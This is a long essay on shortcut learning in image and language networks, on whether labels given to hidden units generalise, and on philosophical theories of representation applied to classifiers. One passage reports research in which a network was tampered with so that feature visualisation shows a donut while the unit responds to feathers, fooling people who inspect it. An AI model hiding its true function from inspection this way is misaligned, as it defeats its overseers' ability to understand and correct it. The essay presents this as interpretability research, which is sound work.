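Testing a network at a new hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If either feature is correlated with COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that uses it will do well at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

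DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared the sharpness and contrast of positive and negative X-rays. It found that both differed in a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but that neither differed in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as markers.

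### Shortcuts in networks trained without labels

Shortcuts also arise in networks that learn without class labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) uses an established name for the problem, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintentional changes in its handler's posture and expression, according to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*.

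Kauffmann and colleagues studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. They trained a simple classifier on its activations to detect COVID-19, using X-rays from the same American hospital and online collection that DeGrave's team had used. Accuracy averaged over the two classes was 88.6 per cent. The classifier was right about every X-ray from the hospital, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative X-rays from the online collection (40 per cent). They traced the similarity between pairs of positive X-rays back to parts of the images and found that it came from text printed on both.

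The original CLIP also relies on text. In pictures of garbage trucks, it used a logo in the corner as evidence that two pictures were alike. Stamping this logo on every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck lowered CLIP's accuracy from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. The accuracy of an ordinary network trained with labels fell only from 83.8 to 83.2 per cent. Removing the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text raised its accuracy on the stamped pictures to 85.0 per cent.

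They blame the training task more than the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and writing in a picture often helps with that. Another version of CLIP came closer to people than any other network in the shuffling and smoothing tests. Those tests did not involve writing, though, and a network that passes a test for one shortcut can still depend on another.

### Why training prefers simple rules

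Grass may be easier to learn than cows even when both predict the label equally well. Training tends to find simple rules, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. Their example is telling white swans from bears. Colour is a simple clue that fails only for polar bears, while shape is more complex but almost always right.

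In one experiment, researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class always had a 0 above a car, and the other had a 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. They trained networks on 50,000 of these pictures and then shuffled one half at a time among the test pictures. Shuffling the photographs did not change accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks solved the problem. In other experiments with artificial data, networks relied on a simple clue that could be right at most 95 per cent of the time and did not use complex clues that were always right.

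Part of the reason is how training adjusts the weights. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), theory for a one-layer network shows that the adjustments for a simple feature keep going in the same direction, while those for a complex feature fluctuate. The network therefore learns the simple feature faster, and once that has lowered the loss, learning the complex feature reduces it less. The paper found the same preference for simple features in images that differ mainly in texture, where networks used a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones predicted the label better.

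Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will give up a simple rule. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. For *N* training pictures, a rule costs

bits to describe the rule + *N* × average extra bits per label,

where the extra bits are the price of predicting the labels less well than possible. In the cow example, using both clues saves about 0.13 bits per picture compared with using grass alone. Suppose that describing a cow's shape takes another 10,000 bits. Adding shape to the rule is then worthwhile only with more than about 75,000 training pictures, and with fewer the network should use grass alone.

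They tested the idea with handwritten digits that also had colours and small watermarks. As the number of training pictures grew, the networks moved from one clue to another much as the theory predicted. But more data doesn't always make a network more reliable. With enough pictures, a network can benefit from learning complex clues that hold only in the training source, such as a long list of watermarks. In the cow example, more data would eventually bring shape into the rule, but grass would still outweigh it because grass is the better clue in that source.

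### Networks that use the background also learn the object

The cow example suggests that a network can give the same answers as a grass detector and still compute the animal's shape. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found something similar in real networks in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of land or water, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

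A ResNet-50 trained on this kind of data did badly when bird and background didn't match. Its accuracy was 73.8 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, and 38.4 per cent when training included no mismatched pictures. The researchers then replaced the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey, without changing the networks. Accuracy for the harder type of bird rose to about 94 per cent in both cases, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained only on birds against grey. The output units had already been responding to the birds, but the backgrounds often outweighed them.

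If that is right, changing the weights in the last layer should fix much of the problem. The researchers kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which all four combinations were equally common. In the cow example, the background would then be right half of the time. Its odds would be even, so its weight would fall from 2.94 to ln 1 = 0. The shape weight would stay at 2.44, and the network would be right 92 per cent of the time on any background.

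On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Average accuracy, calculated with the training set's mix of backgrounds, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the new last layer relied less on the background, which is a good predictor of the label in that mix.

The network had already been trained on ImageNet, so it might have learned about birds there. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those Shah's group used. In one version, the top half was a digit and the bottom half was a coat or a dress. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks got 0 per cent accuracy on the worst combination of digit and clothing, so their predictions seemed not to depend on the clothes at all. Yet a new last layer could tell the coats from the dresses with high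 accuracy.

Training a new last layer does not always work. When images had a car or truck in the bottom half and a digit that always predicted the label, a new last layer could not identify the vehicle well, though it could when the digit was right 99 per cent of the time. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the case where the digit was always right, using a method that ranks a trained network's components by importance, and found that networks do generally learn vehicle features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data and found that shortcuts can still mislead the retrained networks.

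Texture is another case where retraining the last layer helps only partly. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet. The network's share of shape choices in the conflict test rose from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, compared with 81.4 per cent for a network trained entirely on repainted pictures.

The claim that a classifier is only a grass detector can therefore be false in two ways. The output unit may respond to the animal as well as the grass, as the tests with grey backgrounds showed for birds. Even if the output unit always follows the shortcut, a direction in the layer before it may still distinguish the animals.

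### Are adversarial examples the same kind of failure?

Some critics of Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples and shortcuts are one problem. Networks learn superficial correlations that hold in the training distribution, and fail when those correlations break. A new background can break them by accident, while an attacker looks for the small change that breaks them most effectively. On this view, an attack is a worst-case distribution shift, and the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are also superficial correlations.

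As evidence, the critics pointed to a network trained and tested on ImageNet pictures filtered to leave only fine detail. The pictures look plain grey to a person, but the network chose the correct label out of 1,000 half of the time. The critics also argued that adversarial training only replaces some superficial patterns with others. This training lowered one network's accuracy on pictures with artificial fog from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent, although it helps with some other kinds of degradation. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that networks should withstand far more than small changes to pixels, and said the fine-detail result supported their own account.

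A case from factory inspection lies between the two kinds of failure. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple method that flags a product as defective if its photograph differs too much from photographs of good products. When they shrank the photographs with better software, which smooths out jagged detail, the method went from missing 4 per cent of defects to missing 26 per cent, even though nobody had attacked it and the new photographs were of higher quality. The method had depended on the fine detail that the new software removed.

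The argument is weaker for faults specific to a single network. Nakkiran's altered pictures fool one network but rarely another with the same design and training data, so a correlation in the data is a poor explanation for them. They are still out of distribution, since no camera produces them. All of these cases are failures under distribution shift, but learning a superficial correlation explains only some of them. Geirhos and colleagues likewise claimed only that adversarial examples are at least partly a result of shortcut learning (2020).

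### What to call a unit that responds to grass

If a "cow" unit responds mostly to grass, the label "cow" is misleading. But the labels "grass" and "fur texture" are as distal as "cow", because they also describe what was in front of the camera. "Laterality marker" is distal too, since it names an object that someone placed beside a patient.

Some shortcuts need to be described in terms closer to the pixels. For example, the sharpness of an X-ray and the brightness of its borders are properties of the image file, even if a particular hospital's equipment produced them.

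A good label may also need to mention more than one property. In the cow example, the label "responds to cow-shaped animals and to grass, with more weight on grass" predicts that swapping the backgrounds will reduce accuracy to 5 per cent and that the network will have low confidence about a cow on sand. "Cow detector" predicts neither result, and "grass detector" predicts only the first.

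## Do the labels given to hidden units hold for new inputs?

Researchers name a hidden unit after what it responds to in some collection of inputs. The name helps predict behaviour on new inputs only if it also fits inputs outside that collection.

### Four ways to find a label

The most common way to label a hidden unit is to collect the inputs on which its value is highest and look for something they share. Researchers often check the proposed label by showing people these inputs and asking whether it fits.

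Network dissection compares the pixels where a hidden unit is most active with the pixels that people have marked as belonging to each kind of object. Suppose a unit is highly active over 200 pixels, people marked 300 pixels as "dog", and 150 pixels are in both groups. The two groups cover 350 pixels in total, so the overlap score for "dog" is 150/350, or 0.43.

Feature visualisation builds a new picture by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the unit's value. An attacker changes pixels in a similar way, but here the result doesn't have to stay close to any photograph. Extra constraints keep the picture from looking like static.

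The fourth method uses language models to write the explanations. A 2023 OpenAI project checked such explanations by having a language model predict a neuron's activations from the explanation alone, then measuring how well the predictions correlated with the real activations.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that an explanation of a hidden unit should give people an understandable approximation of the unit's intrinsic function, which maps inputs to the unit's value. Each method samples only a tiny part of that function.

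### One neuron with three labels

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron whose apparent label depended on which sentences BERT, a language model, was given. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer included several about the meaning of a song, so "song titles" looked like a good label. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described events on a particular date, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

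Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, since each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, but in only 14 per cent of the random sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions in the layer, which are arbitrary mixes of neurons, and both people found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets of top sentences for those directions. A clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has any special role.

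They explain this partly by geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often near neighbours and have something in common. But each collection occupies its own region of the layer's activations, so the furthest sentences from Quora have little in common with the furthest ones from novels. Some labels hold more widely. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, and for 7.4 per cent in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections.

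### Why examples don't settle the label

The philosopher Tim Räz argues that a set of examples does not fully determine which concept someone means by it. Ten photographs of dogs on lawns are also photographs of pets, furry animals and lawns. Adding a dog on a beach rules out "lawn" but not "pet", and adding a cat that does not activate the unit rules out "pet" but not "animal with a long muzzle". Each new example eliminates some labels, but many others still fit.

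In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, has "multimodal" neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to spiders, to the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Someone who tested this neuron only on wildlife photographs would reasonably call it a spider detector, and would not expect it to respond to the word "spider" on a sheet of paper. "Anything to do with spiders" is a better label, but nobody could have known that from the photographs alone.

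### Hits, misses and false alarms

Many ways of scoring a label can't detect when it is too general or too specific. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active only for the three pets. In the table, a hit is a picture that fits the label and activates the unit. A miss activates the unit but doesn't fit the label, and a false alarm fits the label but doesn't activate the unit.

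| Label | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of pictures exciting the unit that fit the label, and it is perfect for both "animal" and "pet". Precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that excite the unit, and it is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and excite the unit, divided by the number that do at least one, and it is perfect only for "pet". When researchers ask people whether a label fits the inputs that most excite a unit, they measure only recall, so a label that is far too general can get a perfect score.

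The researchers turned this into two tests for scores. The missing-labels test makes a correct label too specific by removing it from a random half of the inputs it fits. The extra-labels test makes the label too general by adding it to inputs it doesn't fit. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

Suppose a label fits 20 of 1,000 pictures, and exactly those 20 excite the unit. Removing the label from ten of them (the missing-labels test) leaves precision at 1, while adding it to 20 other pictures (the extra-labels test) leaves recall at 1. Accuracy falls only from 100 per cent to 99 in the first test and 98 in the second, because most pictures neither fit the label nor excite the unit. Overlap falls to 0.5 in both tests.

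Of the 18 scores they examined, only five passed:

- overlap
- the F1 score, which combines precision and recall
- the area under the precision–recall curve, which does so for every possible threshold for "active"
- correlation
- cosine similarity, a close relative of correlation

Even correlation fails if researchers calculate it from only the inputs that activate the unit most and a few random ones, as the OpenAI project did. In the example with 1,000 pictures, a random sample of 20 from those that don't activate the unit would miss all 20 wrongly labelled ones about two-thirds of the time.

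Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score. They also recommend checking a label on inputs that weren't used to find it. This guards against overfitting, but if both sets of inputs come from Quora, even a perfect score is little evidence that the label holds for text from novels.

### When a feather unit produces a picture of a donut

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that feature visualisation can also mislead people about what a unit does with ordinary photographs, even though the method doesn't depend on a collection of examples in the same way.

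Researchers modified InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, by adding a unit that copies either an existing unit that detects feathers or one that detects donuts. A small extra classifier controls which one it copies by telling photographs from the synthetic pictures that arise during feature visualisation, and it was right 99.49 per cent of the time on new examples. The extra classifier blocks the donut signal for photographs and the feather signal for synthetic pictures, so the added unit responds to feathers in photographs, but visualising it produces a donut. When the researchers made every unit in the last layer produce the wrong picture when visualised, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

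A second method needed no extra classifier. Synthetic pictures usually activate a unit much more than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until activation passes the highest level found with photographs. The synthetic pictures for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then looked nearly the same, and accuracy didn't change.

These networks had been tampered with, but Geirhos and colleagues also tested normal ones. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit shows what the unit responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do. They found that visualisations mostly activate different units.

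The donut picture correctly shows that the modified unit responds to synthetic donuts, but it misleads someone who wants to know how the unit responds to photographs. Likewise, labels based on photographs may not hold for synthetic pictures.

### The case that most neurons have one main job

In 2023, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben reviewed the evidence that networks store human concepts in single units and concluded that units and concepts match only weakly. The figures available then supported this conclusion, as the OpenAI project found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable even by its most generous measure. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Many attributed this to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

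Nick Cammarata, who had started that project, argued in October 2026 that he and others had misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

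Nick Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, long a standard case of polysemanticity. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Cammarata now says it detects a V shape common to both. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also excite the neuron, while round things lower its value. His team changed feature visualisation so that the search had to follow activations like those of real photographs. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's value, not just what raises it.

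If the neuron does detect V shapes, "cats and cars" was a poor label and the neuron never responded to an arbitrary mixture. Researchers can also use the new label to predict how the neuron will respond to things the old one didn't cover, such as flames. But a label can become simpler by becoming more general, and the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues show why researchers need to check for this. To support "V shape" over a vaguer label such as "pointed things", they would need to count pointed things that don't activate the neuron.

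Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated responses arise because a neuron gradually comes to respond to more things during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knows this history can see the connection, but couldn't have predicted the response to "do it yourself" from the label "iy".

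He also warns against taking the 90 per cent too literally, because the figure depends on what counts as one thing and how weak an activation to include. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) supports parts of his case. It studied another Qwen model and found that most neurons had either a single function or one that far outweighed the others. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison. The description "American places" might do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because few random passages are about other American places.

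Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely when a question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at its inputs might reasonably call it polysemantic, although its effect is the same in both cases.

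That finding is narrower than the claim that each neuron has one job, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without adding both at once. It also concerns labels such as "adds *John*", which describe what a neuron does to the output and don't predict which texts will activate it. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers chose neurons by both their inputs and their effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task.

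The new results don't directly contradict those from BERT. Tigges and colleagues studied neurons inside the model's processing blocks, while the "neurons" in BERT were single coordinates of the last layer's output, and there is less reason to expect a coordinate to have its own function.

Other researchers are sceptical of Cammarata's wider conclusions. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a big change to the overall picture. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model must keep active to predict text almost as well as it does with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per word or word fragment in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of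 those neurons had a clear label, a person would have to combine a great many labels to predict the model's answer.

### Does a main job settle what happens on unusual inputs?

What a neuron mostly responds to depends partly on which inputs it usually gets. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes instead. Suppose that 99 of every 100 strong activations come from Colorado and one from a tornado. In a collection of weather reports where tornadoes are 100 times as common relative to Colorado, the two kinds of activation would be about equally frequent, even though the network had not changed. The label "mostly responds to Colorado" can therefore stop being true when the source of the texts changes.

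There is good evidence that some labels hold beyond the data used to find them. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions of neurons to produce new text that excited the neurons more than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. This is a demanding test of whether text that fits the label excites the neuron, but it can't reveal text that excites the neuron without fitting the label (a "miss" in the table).

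An attacker looks for inputs on which a label fails. Sabour and colleagues altered a photograph of a car so that it copied a dog's hidden activations. The label "dog" on a direction in that layer would be wrong for this photograph, even if it had passed every test on ordinary photographs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a similar point about language models and suggests testing the new neuron descriptions on gibberish, on rare words that make models behave strangely, and on prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

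The strength of an activation can matter as well as its source. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) added a single direction to a language model's activations at four strengths, and the model did a different task at each. He also found pairs of directions that each produced one task alone but produced an unrelated task together. He had trained the directions to behave this way, so the results don't show how often this happens without such training.

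Weak activations may also matter more on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied to zero, and the model's average loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. That is a good reason to focus on strong activations when explaining how the model handles ordinary text. But an average can hide large effects on rare inputs, and attacks on image classifiers often combine thousands of changes that are each too small to matter alone.

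## Is a dog unit in error when it fires at something that is not a dog?

When a unit labelled "dog" fires at an altered photograph of a cat, either the unit is in error or its label is wrong. Measuring the unit's value more carefully won't settle which. To call the response an error, people need a standard for what the unit is supposed to respond to. Philosophers have argued since the late 1970s about where such a standard could come from in animals and people.

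Some signs can't be wrong. If smoke in a forest means fire, for example, then wherever there is smoke there was a fire. But someone can think there is a fire when there isn't one. Many philosophers regard this capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). A dog unit that could never misrepresent would be more like smoke than like a thought, and there would be little reason to describe it by anything except the inputs that excite it.

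### The disjunction problem

The simplest causal theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose that dogs cause a certain brain state, and so does a fox in poor light. We want to say that the state means "dog" and is mistaken when the fox causes it, but on this theory the state means "dog or fox" and is right both times, because the fox is one of its causes. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Theories of Mental Content*).

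On the same theory, a dog unit that fires at altered cats means "dog or altered cat" and is never wrong. If extended far enough, the list would include every input that excites the unit, and that full list is part of the unit's intrinsic function.

Besides foxes, electrodes could produce the brain state, and so could the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" Whenever a dog causes the state, the image on the retina does too. Networks have similar causes, since a researcher can set a unit's value directly, some of CLIP's neurons respond to written names, and every dog reaches the unit as an array of pixels. A workable theory has to pick out the causes that fix the content and treat the rest as sources of error or as intermediate steps.

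### What the frog's cells represent

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually an insect but can be a pellet. The pellet has caused a mistake if the cells that trigger the snap represent flies, but not if they represent small, dark, moving things, because the pellet is one.

Fodor used the frog against theories that appeal to evolution. Suppose every fly in the frog's surroundings is small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is. Snapping at flies then helps the frog just as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can't use facts about what helped its ancestors to tell which of the two it is snapping at.

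Ruth Millikan argues that the cells represent food, because food is what the frog's prey-catching system needs when it acts on their signal. Karen Neander argues that they represent something small, dark and moving. In her view, the frog's visual system can't detect food value, so evolution can't have selected it for that ability. Others have argued that the cells represent flies, or small dark moving food, and Daniel Dennett sees no harm in leaving the matter indeterminate. Neander's answer still allows for mistakes, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus, a relay station in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

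"Small dark moving thing" is less distal than "food", since it is closer to what affects the eye, but it still describes something in the pond, such as a pellet. A pattern of light on the retina can't be small, dark or moving in the relevant sense. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, distinguishes two easily confused questions. The first is how far along the causal path the content lies, for instance at the insect or at the light on the eye, and the second is which property of the insect matters, such as its size or its food value. Millikan and Neander disagree about the second, and neither thinks the cells represent light on the retina.

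### What plays the part of selection in a network

Millikan and Neander rely on biological functions. A function in this sense is a job, not an intrinsic function. The pineal gland has the job of secreting melatonin, and a damaged gland still has that job even if it can't do it. On the usual account, a gland's job is whatever past glands did that explains why animals have them now. On this view, error is a kind of malfunction or bad luck.

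Although a network has no ancestors, its weights have their present values because of how earlier versions of it did on labelled pictures during training. Several of these philosophers already accept that learning, as well as evolution, can give a state a function. Training by small adjustments isn't quite selection, because the computer calculates which change would help instead of trying out alternatives and keeping the best one. But the calculation still explains why the unit responds as it does, and the theories need selection only for that explanation.

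People chose the labels, so by their standard the classifier is wrong when it calls the altered cat a dog. But the dog unit may then get its meaning from what the labellers meant by "dog", just as "%" gets its meaning from the people who use it. A theory of how minds represent things can't stop there, because it would be explaining one meaning by another.

For many practical purposes, it is enough that a unit borrows its meaning from the people who use it. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, and people could use the same device as a pressure gauge. How they use it determines which quantity it measures, and so whether a reading is wrong. Similarly, people use the dog output unit to find dogs, so its answer can be wrong. This doesn't explain how a hidden unit could be wrong, because nobody labelled it. If a hidden unit has a function, that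 function comes from what the unit contributed during training.

### Verdicts on the altered cat and the cow on sand

Philosophers built these theories for animals and people, so applying them to a classifier involves some choices. The table covers two cases. In the first, a dog unit fires at a cat photograph that someone has altered by a few brightness steps. In the second, a camel unit fires at a cow on sand after training on the pictures from the earlier example, in which most camels stood on sand.

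| Theory | What fixes the content | Dog unit, altered cat | Camel unit, cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, strict version | What was always present when the unit fired in training | "Dog", error, if it fired only at dogs by the end of training | "Sand", no error |
| Fodor | The cause on which all the other causes depend | "Dog", error, unless the attack uses a fault of one network | "Sand", no error, if the unit uses only sand; no content if it also uses shape |
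| Millikan | What the user of the signal needs | "Dog", error | "Camel", error |
| Neander | What training selected the unit to respond to | Visible and fragile signs of dogs; error if those signs are absent | "Sand and camel shape", right about the sand only |
| Shea | The correlation that explains success at the task | "Dog", error | "Camel", error |

Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it acquired the job of indicating during a learning period. In his strict version, a state indicates dogs only if a dog is there every time the state occurs. The camel unit fires whenever the background is sand, even if it also uses shape, because sand outweighs shape. During training, sand was therefore present every time the unit fired, while a camel was present only 95 per cent of the time. So the unit represents sand, and it is not in error when it fires at a cow standing on sand.

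The philosopher Cameron Buckner objects in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) that the strict version is unrealistic, because real learners make mistakes while they learn. A looser version allows for those mistakes, but then "camel" and "sand" both qualify.

Fodor also argued that learning has no clear end, and that a fox shown just before the end would have set off the state too, so the learner might as well have learned "dog or fox". A network's training usually does have a definite end, after which its weights stay fixed. His point about the fox is harder to answer, because an altered picture of a cat shown just before training ended would have activated the dog unit. Replying that the picture would have been labelled "cat", and that training would have corrected the response, relies on the labeller's intentions, which is exactly what Fodor objected to.

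Dretske worried about creatures with only one way of detecting something. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to mud without oxygen, and a person with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets' function might be to indicate oxygen-free mud or only magnetic north. If it is to indicate north, the magnets made no mistake. In 1986 he proposed that only a creature able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing can definitely represent it. A classifier with fixed weights can detect dogs only through the pixels and can't learn another way. By that test, its dog unit doesn't definitely represent dogs.

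Fodor's own theory doesn't use history. A state means "dog" if dogs cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, while dogs would still cause it if the other things didn't. Foxes, for example, set off the state only because dogs do. Adversarial training gives some support for saying the same of altered cat pictures, because it removes much of their effect while dogs continue to excite the unit. It's also plausible that an attack using patterns common in dog photographs works only because dogs excite the unit. Nakkiran's altered pictures are different, since they exploit accidents in one network's weights. They resemble the electrodes that Adams and Aizawa raised as an objection to Fodor. On his theory, the state doesn't mean "dog" if even one cause would work whether or not dogs did.

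In the cow and camel example, sand and shape affect the unit through separate weights. Deleting either weight leaves the other effect in place, so neither effect depends on the other, and the theory makes neither sand nor shape the unit's content. If the unit uses sand alone, camels excite it only because they stand on sand, and it means "sand". This holds even if sand got its weight only because camels stood on it during training, because Fodor rules out that kind of dependence on the past. For example, a dog may salivate at a bell only because food once made it salivate, but its salivating at the bell doesn't mean "food".

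Pixel patterns are a problem for this theory too. If dogs came to look completely different, they would stop exciting the unit, but the old pixel patterns would still excite it. The effect of dogs on the unit therefore depends on the effect of the patterns, which is the reverse of what the theory needs for the unit to mean "dog".

**Millikan.** For Millikan, a signal passes between a producer and a user, and it represents whatever has to be true for the user to do its job in the usual way. Suppose a wildlife survey has long used the camel unit to count camels. The count comes out right only if the unit fires at camels, so it means "camel" and the cow on sand is an error. The unit may be wrong quite often, as long as it has been right often enough to be worth using. If another team had long used the same scores to map deserts, the unit would mean "sand" for them. (Frances Egan goes further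 and treats such content as a gloss that suits the purposes of whoever is explaining the system.)

For a hidden unit, the user is the next layer. The theory's answer is stranger here, because a unit that responds only to sand would mean "camel" if the next layer's success depended on the unit firing when camels were present. Millikan accepts a similar result for the kimu, creatures Paul Pietroski imagined that enjoy seeing red. Every morning they climb a hill to see it, and so they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection preserves their sensitivity to red only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, their inner state means something like "fewer snorf this way", although a kimu would happily walk up to a red flag planted among snorf.

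On Neander's theory, the dog unit represents what training selected it to respond to. That includes fur, muzzles and non-robust features, which are fragile patterns that helped it classify ordinary photographs. An altered picture of a cat with such a pattern therefore contains part of what the unit is supposed to respond to. Nakkiran's pictures contain none of these features, so the response to them is plainly an error. The theory treats the two kinds of picture differently even when they look identical to a person and the classifier gives both the same wrong label.

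Neander also explains why the frog's cells don't represent patterns of light. Evolution favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the prey, not the reverse. The same reasoning works for a unit that responds to fur, but less well for one that responds to the brightness of an X-ray's borders. That brightness predicted the label by itself, and responding to it wasn't a means of detecting anything in the patient.

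Nicholas Shea starts with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces from a range of inputs and that learning, natural selection, survival or design has stabilised. Labelling many different dog pictures "dog" easily qualifies as a task function of a trained classifier. The classifier's inner states then get their content from the relations to the world that explain its success, usually correlations. The dog score's correlation with dogs explains that success, so the score is in error when it fires at the altered cat. The content of a hidden unit for sand is less clear, because the unit correlates perfectly with sand and at 95 per cent with camels, and both correlations seem to help explain the network's success.

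No measurement of the two networks could settle which verdict is right, because the theories agree about which pictures excite which unit. They disagree about whether a signal's content should explain why the signal was useful, as Millikan holds, or describe what triggers it, as Neander holds.

Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect copy of himself formed by a freak collision of particles. On the standard versions of theories that rely on history, Swampman's brain states mean nothing, although Davidson's friends couldn't tell the two apart. Likewise, a duplicate classifier that arose by chance, without training, would make no errors about dogs until people began to use it. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject the theories. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman are mistaken, much as someone in 1700 could have imagined water that wasn't H₂O.

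### Artefacts

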